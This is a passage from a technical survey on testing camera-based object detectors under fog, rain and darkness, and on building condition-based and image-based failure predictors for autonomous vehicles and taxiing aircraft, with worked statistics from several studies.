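The two YOLO versions differ by only 0.02 in fog, too little to rank them. The coefficients vary widely from image to image (the standard deviation for YOLOv11s is 0.275), so the standard error of each average is nearly 0.03.

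### What the coefficient measures

The definition compares a detector's output with its own output on the clean image. If the detector mistakes a lorry for a bus in the clean image and keeps doing so in fog, that does not count as a failure. A useless detector that always reports a car in the middle of the image would have an AFFC of 1. To use AFFC for a performance map, a tester should include only objects that the detector detects correctly in the clean image.

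Pettersen and Zhu also considered only the best-recognised object in each image. A detector can stop detecting nine cars out of ten and still pass if it detects the most obvious one. Conversely, if its highest score moves from one car to another, the test would count a failure even though the detector still finds both.

The program that adds the weather may also cause the first failure. In the snow images, all the detectors' confidence fell sharply between intensities of 0 and 0.025, then recovered. If a detector misses a car at 0.025 but detects it from 0.05 to 0.60, its coefficient is still 0.025. Pettersen and Zhu attribute this drop, and two sudden drops in rain at about 0.4 and 0.6, to the program because every detector's confidence fell at the same intensities.

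The darkness results have a similar explanation. If the program only scales brightness down, then at 90% darkness a car with a brightness of 40 on a road with a brightness of 100 becomes a car at 4 on a road at 10. A detector can still use that difference in an image without noise, but a real camera adds noise at night. The detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested lost at least half their mAP50 on real night images. An AFFC of 0.9 for darkness is therefore no reason to expect good performance at night.

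### Why "70% fog" is not an operating limit

Faster R-CNN fails at an average fog intensity of 0.70, so by that point it has already failed on about half the images. The paper treats this average as a limit above which one can expect the detector to fail. A stricter limit is the intensity at which the detector has failed on only 5% of images. The standard deviation is 0.184, so if the failure points are roughly normally distributed, this limit is about 0.70 − 1.645 × 0.184 = 0.40. For YOLOv11s it is about 0.16. The gap between the two detectors grows from 0.09 on average to about 0.24 at the stricter limit because YOLOv11s's failure points vary more.

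Like CARLA's fog setting, this intensity has no physical unit, so even 0.40 can't be compared with a visibility reading. There may be no equivalent visibility. For example, if the program left 30% of the contrast at every distance, the fog formula would give a visibility of 50 metres for a car 20 metres away and 150 metres for a car 60 metres away in the same image.

The choice of scale can even reverse a ranking. Suppose detector A first fails at fog intensities of 0.2 and 0.8 on two images, and detector B at 0.45 on both. A seems more robust because its AFFC is higher, 0.50 to 0.45. But if visibility in metres is 30 divided by the intensity, A first fails at 150 and 37.5 metres, or 94 on average, and B at 67. B now seems more robust because it keeps working at lower visibility on average. Pettersen and Zhu agree that fog intensity must be converted to visibility, and rain intensity to millimetres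 per hour, before a threshold is useful in practice.

### What retraining changed

The same paper used AFFC to compare four versions of a YOLOv5s model that finds cones for Oxford Brookes University's autonomous racing car. The original had an average AFFC of 83.9%. The average rose to 89.6% after further training on images with synthetic weather and lighting, and on more images of orange cones. Most of the gain came from sun flare (65% to 92.5%) and brightness (86.7% to 100%). Scores in rain and darkness improved by 2 to 5 percentage points across the retrained versions, while scores in fog showed no clear pattern. In snow, the original scored higher (72.4%) than the best retrained version (69.7%).

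Two more rounds of training, the second with real images of bad weather and light, lowered the overall average slightly. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that the returns were diminishing and that the model may have forgotten some of what it had learned. The evidence for forgetting is weak because the differences are small, and there is only one model per stage and 100 test images. The improvement may partly reflect training on the same seven kinds of synthetic condition used in the test, and measuring the gain in real rain would require real images.

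An ordinary YOLOv5s reached an absolute score of 43.0% on street scenes, and the racing team's original version reached 83.9% on cones, before any weather training. Both have the same architecture, so a robustness score applies to a particular trained model and task.

### Aircraft against a clear sky

An older example from aviation has a simpler failure measure and many more images. Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *AVOIDDS*, used the flight simulator X-Plane 11 to produce 72,000 labelled images, each with one other aircraft in view. They trained one YOLOv8 detector on 64,800 of them. They trained a second on 6,944 images from around Palo Alto with little or no cloud, taken before 3 p.m. Both were tested on the remaining 7,200 images, with these mAP values:

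| Condition | Full training | Limited training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 150 m | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 150–500 m | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Over 500 m | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Clear | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| High cirrus | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Scattered cloud | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Broken cloud | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Overcast | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Stratus | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Palo Alto | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Boston | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Oshkosh | 0.81 | 0.77 |
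| Reno | 0.87 | 0.72 |

Both detectors did worse in clear weather than in most kinds of cloud, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that an aircraft blends into the terrain in clear air, or that clouds provide a paler background with more contrast. The effect is small for the fully trained detector, whose recall was 0.905 in clear weather and 0.920 under overcast skies. With 1,200 images of each, that difference could be due to chance.

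For the detector with limited training, the loss in clear weather is much larger and comes mainly from false positives. Its precision was 0.82 in clear weather and 0.95 under scattered cloud. That fits the first explanation, because clear air exposes the ground, and the ground in three of the four regions was new to this detector. Results for clear weather at Palo Alto alone would test this explanation. The test set has about 300 images for each pair of cloud type and region, but the published tables vary only one factor at a time.

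One-factor tables can also understate a problem. Smyers and colleagues placed the Boeing 737s at an average distance of 600 metres and the two smaller types at 400, to allow for their difference in size. As a result, nearly half the aircraft beyond 500 metres were Boeings, which the fully trained detector hardly ever missed. Its recall beyond 500 metres was 0.82 overall, but the published figures imply that it was only about two-thirds for the smaller aircraft.

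A reader can quickly check such a table by comparing the average across groups with the overall figure. The recalls for the six cloud types average 0.907, which matches the overall recall. Aircraft below and above the camera form two groups of almost the same size, so their recalls should also average about 0.907. They are listed as 0.844 and 0.917, which average only 0.88, so one of the two is probably a misprint.

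The researchers then connected the detectors to a collision-avoidance system and simulated 8,640 encounters, all of which would have ended in a near mid-air collision without a manoeuvre. With the fully trained detector, 14.3% still did. Stratus cloud had the worst mAP but a typical rate of 14.2%, while clear weather had the highest rate, 15.8%. Part of the explanation may be that once the camera had detected the other aircraft, the simulated system got the position from that aircraft itself, so a badly placed box lowered mAP but did not make avoidance worse. The differences between cloud types are also small given that each rate has a standard error of about one percentage point.

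These detectors were trained and tested on images from the same simulator, which avoids the mismatch in the NIST study. However, the results don't show how well either detector would find a real aircraft. Smyers and colleagues leave that question for further study.

### The same question asked of real images

Factor studies start from real images and look for the properties that separate the objects a detector finds from those it misses. In *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020) did this with nuScenes, a collection of drives through Boston and Singapore. They tested three detectors on 126,000 objects within 50 metres of the car and recorded 22 factors, including speed, occlusion, time of day and the object's position in the image. For each factor, they grouped similar objects, calculated each group's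 recall, and subtracted the lowest from the highest.

The size of the object's box mattered most. Recall rose from zero for the smallest boxes to almost 90%, then fell for objects so close that they filled the picture. A detector needed a box with an area of at least 200 to 400 pixels (400 pixels is only 20 by 20). The object's orientation changed recall by about 20 percentage points, with vehicles and people easier to detect from the front or back than from the side. All three detectors had this pattern. A simulated map made only with cars seen from behind would therefore overestimate recall for cars crossing the road.

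The study is also relevant to the detectors that the NIST team had trained only on COCO. When Ponn and colleagues gave a COCO-trained Faster R-CNN further training on nuScenes images, its results improved on every measure. If real street images differ enough from COCO to noticeably reduce performance, rendered images may well differ enough too.

Real images remove doubts about rendering but make it harder to separate causes, because the factors vary together. For example, distant objects have small bounding boxes, and pedestrians have smaller ones than lorries. Ponn and colleagues trained a model to predict each factor from the other 21 and used the results to drop most of the factors that added little, such as a label for night when the time was already known. They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict from the remaining 15 factors whether a detector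 would find an object. They used a method called SHAP to divide each prediction among the factors. In their illustration, the average prediction is 0.63 and the prediction for a car 30 metres away is 0.70, because being a car raises the figure by more than the distance lowers it. However, SHAP explains the forest rather than the detector, and it can still divide the credit wrongly between factors that vary together.

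The measure of influence tends to be higher for factors with many small groups. The study excluded groups of 100 objects or fewer, but if ten groups of about 100 all had a true recall of 0.60, chance alone would typically produce a difference of 0.15 between the best and worst measured recall. The real uncertainty is larger because the same parked car appears in successive images.

Weather is the most poorly recorded condition in most real data. Ponn and colleagues cite one study in which bad weather lowered mAP by about 3% and another in which the drop was 27%. Without the rain rate or visibility, we can't tell whether the difference came from the detectors or the weather.

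### A checklist

1. Units. Someone should be able to measure each axis outdoors, in metres of visibility or millimetres of rain per hour. That is necessary but may not be enough. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, watched fixed targets up to 250 metres away for two years with instruments all over the site. Sensor performance often followed rain rate or visibility, but wet sensor windows and wet targets also affected it. They call it "problematic" to name the severity at which a sensor becomes untrustworthy. A limit taken from a map therefore needs a margin.

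2. Sample size per cell. The total number of images can be misleading. The 7,200 test images in *AVOIDDS* come to 25 for each combination of cloud, region, aircraft and time of day. If a detector finds 23 of 25 aircraft, its true recall could be anywhere from 75% to 98%.

3. Interactions tested. A table for fog and another for darkness don't give the result for fog at night. Where the testers did vary conditions together, as in the NIST study, the reader should check whether the published figures keep the combinations separate or average over them.

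4. Model version. The map should name the trained weights, the training data, the image size and the confidence threshold. "Detectron2" in Pettersen and Zhu's table is the name of a software library that contains several detectors, Faster R-CNN among them, so the name doesn't identify the model.

5. Evidence of real-world validity. A real test supports only the conditions it included. The NIST team's two drives support the simulated results for obstruction, so an engineer who wants to use the fog axis still needs real images in fog of known visibility.

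## Building a predictor from measured conditions

A condition-based predictor takes the conditions the vehicle measures, looks up the performance measured in tests under those conditions on the performance map, subtracts a margin for errors, and compares the result with the failure criterion. Suppose a car measures a visibility of 180 metres, and the map gives a recall of 0.89 at that visibility. Subtracting a margin of 0.11 leaves 0.78, so the predictor warns if the task requires at least 0.80.

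A predictor built from measured conditions needs neither the image nor access to the perception model's internals, so it also works with a detector bought from a supplier. Given a weather forecast, it can predict failures before the vehicle sets off.

### Table, curve, tree or Gaussian process

A table is the easiest form to review, since an engineer can trace every prediction back to the tests in one cell, but it is impractical when there are many conditions. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) divided the conditions for an aircraft taxiing along a runway into 16 times of day, six cloud types, four rain levels, eight starting positions, and skid marks or none. Even these coarse steps give 6,144 combinations, and the researchers had 500 simulated runs, so most cells of a table would have been empty.

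Regression estimates performance between measured conditions by fitting a curve with a few coefficients, but the choice of curve affects the estimate. For example, a detector might have a recall of 0.95 at 200 metres of visibility and 0.65 at 100 metres. A straight line through these two points reaches 0.80 at 150 metres, while a logistic curve through them, the usual choice for probabilities, reaches it at 133 metres. Only tests between 100 and 200 metres can show which curve is more accurate.

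A decision tree splits the tests by one condition at a time, for example by whether rain is above or below 5 mm/h and then by day or night, until each group (a leaf) contains tests with similar results. It handles interactions well, such as rain that affects results only at night, and people can read it as a list of rules. However, its predictions change abruptly at each split, such as at 5 mm/h of rain.

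A Gaussian process is smooth, and its standard errors help set the margin. It takes more computation than the other forms, but engineers can evaluate it in advance on a fine grid and store the results in the vehicle as a table.

### Where the measurements come from

Weather services can supply current and forecast visibility, rain rate and cloud cover for a whole route. But their instruments may be kilometres from the road, and fog is often patchy. Airports have less of this problem because they can measure visibility beside the runway.

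Sensors on the vehicle measure conditions at its location, with a delay. If a car travelling at 50 km/h averages its visibility readings over ten seconds, the average covers the last 139 metres of road, so the car can be well inside a fog bank before the reading reflects it. A rain sensor behind the windscreen also responds to spray from other vehicles, which the map may not include.

The camera can also measure lighting conditions. Tran and Park (2021), in *Robustness Enhancement of Object Detection in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)*, classified the light by averaging the grey values of an image's pixels, on a scale from 0 to 255. An average of 50 or more meant daytime, 20 to 50 twilight, 10 to 20 night with street lights, and below 10 night without them. Their system alerts a remote server when the class changes. They chose the three thresholds by trial and report no accuracy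 for the classifier. It could mistake day for twilight if a black lorry filled the view, or twilight for day if the camera lengthened its exposure in the dark.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can recognise many more conditions without special training. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested four of them as "ODD sensors". They collected ten images for each of 232 conditions, including road markings, signs, scenery and 12 kinds of weather, and gave the models a list of possible labels. The recall figures show how often a model named the condition that the researchers had assigned to the image:

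| Model | All conditions | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 |

The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice among the three best models. With a plain list of all the labels, GPT-4o had a recall of 0.40. Splitting the task among five "experts" (for weather, signs and so on) raised this to 0.59, and adding instructions to reason through the visible evidence raised it to 0.73. This best version used about 18 times as many tokens as the plain list and sent each image to the model five times. Telling the model to check its own answers lowered recall to 0.36, and making it identify the type of road first lowered it to 0.22.

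Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a stand-alone sensor in a vehicle, though it may be useful for checking routes in advance. The weather scores come from only 120 images, so Maverick's lead over GPT-4o is just six images and could be chance. The images were also easy, mostly taken by day and chosen to show the condition clearly. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

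Each image had only one label, so the researchers couldn't count false alarms in this test. They could count them on Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street images with more common, easily visible elements such as standard signs. GPT-4o found 92% of those elements with a precision of 0.82, and Gemini found 98% with a precision of 0.71. A false alarm could make a vehicle stop in traffic for no reason, but a missed condition is worse for a condition-based predictor. If the model misses fog, the predictor uses the recall for clear air.

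Even a correct label may be too broad. A parking study discussed below puts all visibilities from 60 to 244 metres in one class of fog. In the example, recall ranges from below 0.65 to at least 0.95 within that class. A predictor that receives only the label has to assume the worst value, so it will warn at every visibility in the class.

### The margin for a wrong reading

Between 100 and 200 metres of visibility, recall in the example rises by 0.30, or 0.003 per metre. A reading that is 30 metres too high therefore raises the predicted recall by 0.003 × 30 = 0.09. If the true visibility is 125 metres but the sensor reads 155 metres, actual recall is 0.725, which is below the required 0.80, but the predictor calculates 0.815 and gives no warning.

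If the error never exceeds 30 metres, subtracting 0.09 from every prediction prevents this. The car then gets a warning whenever the reading is below 180 metres, although the detector is good enough down to 150.

The map has errors of its own. If these are independent of the sensor's errors and both are roughly normally distributed, a margin that covers 95% of cases is

margin = 1.645 × √( (*b* × *σ*<sub>v</sub>)² + *σ*<sub>m</sub>² )

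where *b* is the slope of the map, *σ*<sub>v</sub> the standard deviation of the visibility reading and *σ*<sub>m</sub> the standard error of the map. Suppose the reading is at most 30 metres too high 95% of the time, so *σ*<sub>v</sub> is about 18 metres. With 100 test objects per condition, *σ*<sub>m</sub> is about 0.036. The margin comes to 0.11, and the car needs a reading of at least 186 metres to avoid a warning.

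The formula also shows that improving the sensor should come first. A sensor with a third of the error would lower the margin to 0.07, whereas testing four times as many objects would lower it only to 0.095. Either change would reduce unnecessary warnings. With the original sensor and map, a car in a true visibility of 170 metres would usually get a warning, even though its detector's recall is 0.86.

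This calculation fails if the map has a sharp edge. Suppose recall is 0.95 above 160 metres and 0.40 below. At a reading of 180 metres the map is flat, so the slope term adds nothing to the margin, yet the true visibility could be 155 metres. It is safer to use the lowest recall within the range of visibilities that fit the reading. The formula also doesn't account for a sensor that always reads too high. Engineers have to find such a bias by comparing the sensor with a better instrument, because averaging more readings won't remove it.

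### Learning when to warn from simulated runs

Torfah, Sanjit Seshia and their colleagues start from whole simulated runs instead of a performance map. They label each stretch of a run safe or unsafe and train a monitor to predict the label from quantities the vehicle can observe. They call this an ODD monitor, although it learns the conditions in which the system is safe rather than those the ODD specifies.

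The researchers' main example is TaxiNet, a neural network that Boeing developed for a US defence research programme. It uses a camera image to estimate how far an aircraft is to the left or right of the runway's centreline, and a controller steers accordingly. The researchers treated the network as a black box and didn't know which images Boeing had trained it on.

A program written in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes, described the conditions. The time of day ranged from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. It rained in a third of the scenes, always with one of the three cloud types compatible with rain. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and pointed up to 30 degrees away from it. The VerifAI toolkit sampled scenes from this description and ran them in X-Plane.

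The aircraft had to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. A monitor has to warn before the aircraft strays, so the researchers labelled each time step by what happened later in the run. They skipped the next five steps and labelled the current one safe if the aircraft met the requirement in at least eight of the ten after that. The label for step 40, for instance, depended on steps 46 to 55. The five-step gap should be long enough for a backup system to take over.

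Next, Torfah and colleagues removed from the data everything that a real aircraft couldn't reliably observe, such as its true distance from the centreline. They also advise against giving this monitor the camera images or the network's output, since those are in doubt. Removing information can leave two identical records with opposite labels. An engineer can then label both unsafe, which is cautious, or average the labels.

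They trained decision trees on the 500 runs, weighting the errors so that the trees would miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. The first tree used only the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It gave warnings mainly between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather, when the aircraft's own shadow caused errors in TaxiNet. Warnings were much rarer on very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow. An earlier study had found the same cause by hand, and retraining the network on clear afternoon images had removed the problem.

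With this monitor, the aircraft still left the runway in many runs, near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. The researchers added skid marks to the monitor's inputs and gave it the last ten time steps instead of one, because the aircraft could recover from a short patch. The new monitor handed over to a backup controller after ten steps on skid marks and switched back to TaxiNet once the aircraft had passed them.

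The first monitor failed because its inputs didn't include the cause of the perception failures, so more runs with the same inputs wouldn't have helped. The simulator supplied the second monitor with information about skid marks. A real aircraft would have to get that information from an airport's runway survey or another sensor.

Engineers can also refine a monitor with counterexamples. They simulate the system with a candidate monitor, search for runs in which it warned needlessly or failed to warn, add those runs to the training data, and retrain it. Torfah and colleagues propose this as an extension, and *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* develops it with a case study in automated driving. Because the search targets failures, the runs it finds can't be used on their own to estimate the monitor's overall error rate.

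The TaxiNet study illustrates its monitors with individual runs and gives no rates of false alarms or missed dangers. It also used X-Plane throughout, both to train the network and to build the monitor. The study is good evidence that a tree can find causes that engineers recognise, but it doesn't show how well the monitor would work on a real runway.

### A statistical limit for each leaf

Michael Kläs and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany developed a predictor that estimates how often the perception model is wrong, with a statistical guarantee. They call it an uncertainty wrapper because it surrounds the model without changing it. One reason to keep the wrapper separate, according to *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* (2018), is that a model and an estimate of its uncertainty don't necessarily need the same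 inputs. For example, a rain sensor's reading helps predict whether the model will miss a pedestrian, even though the sensor can't detect pedestrians itself.

Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how a wrapper works. Engineers list quality factors, such as rain or dirt on the lens, and decide how to measure each one. For many test images, they record these factors and whether the model was right, then fit a decision tree that separates conditions with high error rates from those with low ones. They then replace these error rates with ones calculated from a separate set of images, because a tree tends to look too good on the images it was fitted to.

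Suppose one leaf contains images taken in rain above 5 mm/h at dusk, and 200 images from the second set fall into it. The model is wrong on 10 of them, an error rate of 5%. The true rate could be higher, so the wrapper reports an upper limit at a chosen level of confidence. One way to calculate it is the upper end of the Wilson interval. For a one-sided limit at 99% confidence, *z* is 2.33, which gives

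( 0.05 + 0.0135 + 2.33 × 0.0165 ) / 1.027 = 0.099.

The wrapper therefore reports an error probability of 9.9% whenever the vehicle meets these conditions. If the task allows at most 8%, the wrapper warns, although the measured error rate was 5%. With 2,000 images and 100 errors, the reported probability would be 6.3% and the wrapper would not warn.

Small leaves are a problem for the same reason. If the model makes no errors on *n* images, the limit at 99% confidence is 1 − 0.01<sup>1/*n*</sup>. This is 2.3% for 200 images and 8.8% for 50, so a leaf with 50 images cannot meet an 8% requirement. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applied the method at 99% confidence to a model that identifies cell types, and removed leaves with fewer than 200 data points for lymphocytes and fewer than 50 for other cell types.

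In one version, that study also grew separate trees for cells the model had assigned to the type in question and cells it hadn't. The same split would suit a pedestrian detector, whose errors are false alarms when it reports a pedestrian and misses when it reports none. Fog may make misses much more common without changing the rate of false alarms.

A wrapper also estimates the probability that the vehicle has left the area or conditions for which the second set of images is valid, for example by checking the vehicle's GPS position. If this probability is at most 2% and the leaf's limit is 9.9%, adding them gives a cautious overall limit of 11.9%.

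The guarantee covers only the average error rate in a leaf, and it holds only if the second set represents the conditions of use. A limit computed from simulated images applies only to simulated images. Tests chosen to lie near the performance boundary don't represent the conditions of use either, and several frames from one scene don't count as separate images. With 20 leaves at 99% confidence each, the chance that at least one limit is too low can be as high as 20%.

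Another weakness of the tree is that its estimates jump at each split. Pedestrians at 14.9 and 15.1 metres may fall into different leaves with very different error rates. Gerber and colleagues tested five smoother alternatives on pedestrian detection with YOLOv3 in CARLA, at distances up to 25 metres. In a fuzzy decision tree, for example, an input near a split belongs partly to both sides, so its estimate is a weighted average of the leaves' error rates. If the leaves have error rates of 5% and 12% and equal weights, the estimate is 8.5%.

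All five methods gave smoother estimates, but they were harder to interpret and took longer to compute. A fuzzy tree eight levels deep can use up to 256 leaves for one prediction, while an ordinary tree uses one. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for none). Some components of the score improved and others got worse. Random forests, which average many ordinary trees, were the most promising.

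A deployed wrapper would have to use the stopping distance instead of the distance to the pedestrian, as in a performance map. Stopping distance changes gradually with speed, so smoothing would still be useful.

### Following an aircraft through time

An aircraft one metre from the centreline is in more danger if it is drifting outwards than if it is steering back. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) accounts for this with a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain quantities by conditional probabilities and repeats those links from one time step to the next. The aircraft in this study also steered by a neural network that estimates its distance from the centreline, and the Bayesian network was used to estimate how likely the true distance was to exceed 2 metres.

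The model divides the width of the runway into nine intervals, seven of them within 2 metres of the centreline. At each step, it calculates the probability of each interval from the previous position, the neural network's last estimates of distance and heading, the current image, and a check for unusual images. An ensemble of 280 decision trees converts the image into probabilities. The model also predicts six steps of 0.33 seconds ahead. This is about 2 seconds in total, roughly the time an aircraft takes to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre line.

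In the model, taxiing no longer counts as assured if the probability of being more than 2 metres off reaches 30%. The team and its industrial partners chose the 30% threshold by judgement, to keep the aircraft on the runway without stopping it too often. They translated the probabilities into commands to continue, slow down or stop.

Weather and time of day are not inputs during operation. They enter through the simulated images, which covered clear and overcast skies between 7.30 a.m. and 2 p.m. The result is therefore an image-based predictor built from varied conditions. The researchers tested it in combinations of weather and time that neither it nor the neural network had met before. The table compares it with the neural network's own estimates:

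| Network's training images | Test | Violations recognised: network / Bayesian model | Safe positions recognised: network / Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Clear, 7.30 a.m. | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 1.00 |
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Clear, 10.15 a.m. | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 1.00 |
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Overcast, 7.30 a.m. | 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 1.00 |
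| Clear weather only | Overcast, 12.15 p.m. | 0.01 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.80 |
| Clear weather only | Clear, 11.45 a.m. | 0.20 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.98 |

The fourth row is the most informative. Under an overcast sky, the network trained in clear weather recognised only 1% of the positions more than 2 metres from the centreline. The Bayesian model recognised 99%, but it also flagged 20% of the safe positions. The perfect scores in the first three rows may come from few independent runs, so they deserve some caution. Asaadi and colleagues say they are "cautiously optimistic".

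The model spreads its probability evenly over the nine intervals when its inputs are unlike the data it was built from. The researchers count this as an advantage, but only two of the intervals lie beyond 2 metres, so an even spread gives a probability of 2/9, or 22%, of being too far off. That is below the 30% threshold, so the aircraft would keep going unless another rule stopped it.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses measured conditions as run-time inputs to assess the obstacle detector of a self-parking car. The method traces the hazard of hitting a pedestrian back to measurable conditions, such as illumination in lux and visibility in metres, and sets limits for each. A Bayesian network combines these conditions with the completeness of the training data and the detector's own uncertainty,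 measured by running it several times with random parts switched off. During operation, the network uses the conditions the car observes to update the probability that the detector is working safely.

Experts supply the initial probabilities, which simulation results can correct. The researchers also use decision trees to adjust the limits on the conditions after simulated runs. Their published example shows why someone should read the resulting rules before using them. For the same light and sun, one rule excludes all speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain is light enough. In heavier rain at those speeds, the rules allow driving only when the fog figure is below 2,615 metres, which is backwards if the figure means visibility, as it does in their list of conditions. The researchers describe their software as a proof of concept, and its confidence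 scores still need to be compared with the detector's actual errors.

### Conditions that nobody has tested

A look-up returns a number even for conditions far from any test, so the predictor must also compare the present conditions with those in the data. Checking each parameter's range separately is not enough. If the tests covered only foggy days and clear nights, fog at night is within both ranges but is untested.

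Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose a graded check. Each recorded condition gets a bell-shaped function that is 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. The scores from all recorded conditions combine as

score = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) … (1 − *a*<sub>*N*</sub>).

If two recorded conditions each contribute 0.6 and the others contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The researchers used held-out recorded conditions to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes about 10% of conditions like those in the data.

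The method was tested on recorded flight states for the two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, 622,110 for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. More than 99% of the test states it accepted were inside the known operating range. But it accepted only 59% of the valid states for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the range. A predictor with this check would rarely give a figure for untested conditions, but would often give none for normal conditions.

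The method avoids the main fault of the convex hull, a simpler method that draws the tightest boundary without dents around all the data and so can enclose regions with no data. In a test where the researchers deliberately left a region out of the recordings, the hull wrongly accepted 55% of the states in that region. The new method accepted 4%, and 0.6% when the researchers also supplied examples of states to exclude.

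Christensen and colleagues stress that the score measures how much data there is for a condition, not whether it is safe to operate in. If a detector was tested a thousand times in thick fog and failed every time, thick fog still gets a high score. The check therefore has to be used alongside a performance map. They haven't evaluated the check under distribution shift.

### What an average can decide

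The main objection to condition-based predictors is that measured conditions determine only average performance. Every frame taken in the same measured conditions gets the same prediction. If recall in a given fog is 0.80, the detector misses one object in five on average, but the predictor can't identify which objects it will miss.

This limits how well even a perfect map can pick out failures. Suppose half the frames come from clear air, where the detector fails on 5%, and half from fog, where it fails on 35%. A predictor that scores each frame by the exact failure rate for its condition has an AUROC of 0.73 over all the frames. On the fog frames alone, its AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing.

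Many decisions don't depend on knowing which individual frames will fail. An operator deciding whether a driverless shuttle may run this morning needs to know how many objects in a thousand the detector will miss, and 350 would be too many regardless of which objects they were. Predicted miss rates can also help the operator choose a speed. If the map predicts a recall of 0.72 at a stopping distance of 51 metres and 0.90 at 26 metres, slowing the shuttle until it can stop in 26 metres reduces the expected misses, even though nobody knows which frames would have failed.

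Average recall is enough to decide whether a shuttle may run and how fast, provided the average describes the objects that matter. If 90% of the objects are cars with a recall of 0.95 and 10% are pedestrians with a recall of 0.50, the overall recall is 0.905, and the shuttle would run. It would not run if recall were predicted separately for pedestrians. But no average can be used to trigger an emergency brake, because it doesn't show whether the detector has just missed someone. Any evidence of a miss would be in the image or in the detector's response to it.

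## Building a predictor from the image and the detector's internal signals

An image-based predictor learns to recognise that evidence from examples. Engineers run the detector on labelled images, record where it fails, and train a second, smaller model to tell the failures from the successes. This second model can take as input the image or the detector's activations, which are the numbers the detector's internal layers produce while processing the image. Simulated or altered images can supply examples of failures in rare conditions such as fog.

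### From labelled images to a warning

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the finished detector, unchanged, on labelled images under many conditions.
2. Compare its boxes with the labels and compute each frame's performance, such as its recall or whether it contains a missed object.
3. Extract features from each frame, for example the average of each channel of activations.
4. Train a classifier to predict failure, or a regression model to predict the performance figure.
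5. Calibrate the output on scenes that played no part in the earlier steps.

The images in step 1 must be new to the detector. It finds nearly everything in its own training images, so they contain too few failures for the predictor to learn from. Rahman and colleagues used 60% of their images to train the detector and 20% to train the predictor, and tested both on the rest. All versions of a scene should also stay in the same part of the split, because otherwise the predictor can score well by memorizing which streets are difficult.

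The choice in step 2 affects what the predictor learns. Suppose a detector has an independent 10% chance of missing each object. A frame with one object then has a 10% chance of containing a miss, and a frame with ten objects has a 65% chance. If the label is "at least one miss", a predictor can do well just by recognising crowded frames.

Calibration is necessary because training sets usually contain far more failures than occur in use. If half the training frames are failures, but only 15% of frames in use are, the output has to be corrected:

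true odds = output odds × (failure odds in use / failure odds in training)

An output of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.15/0.85 gives 0.71, or a failure probability of 41%. The correction works only if failures in use look like those in training, and testing on held-out simulated scenes can't show whether they do.

### What the predictor can look at

| Input | Cost | Typical failure |
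|---|---|---|
| Raw image | a separate network for every frame | recognises difficult scenes but not weaknesses peculiar to this detector |
| Early activations | access to the detector's internals; large arrays to summarise | reacts to harmless changes in appearance |
| Late activations | access to the detector's internals | small objects may have left no trace |
| Confidence scores | almost none | a missed object may have no score |
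| Disagreement | a second model, camera or frame | both sides miss the same object |

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a driving model on real journeys, recorded where its manoeuvres differed from the human driver's, and trained a predictor to recognise such places in advance from camera images. For object detection, Rahman and colleagues tried features from separate networks trained to classify photographs of objects or places. These gave AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.85 on familiar data, compared with 0.80 to 0.90 for the detector's own activations. Much of the evidence is therefore in the image and can be extracted by networks other than the detector.

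Confidence scores are more useful to a trained classifier than the poor results for single scores suggest. In *LFA*, a classifier that used only the scores reached AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85, and on BDD100K it slightly outperformed one that used the detector's last layer.

The most useful layers differ between studies. Yatbaz and colleagues got their best results for LiDAR from early and middle layers, and adding a later layer made the results worse. The camera monitor in *LFA* learned to give the earliest of four layers almost no weight. It gave the most weight to the second layer for KITTI and the third for BDD100K, which has more varied weather and light. Engineers therefore have to test the layers for each detector and data set.

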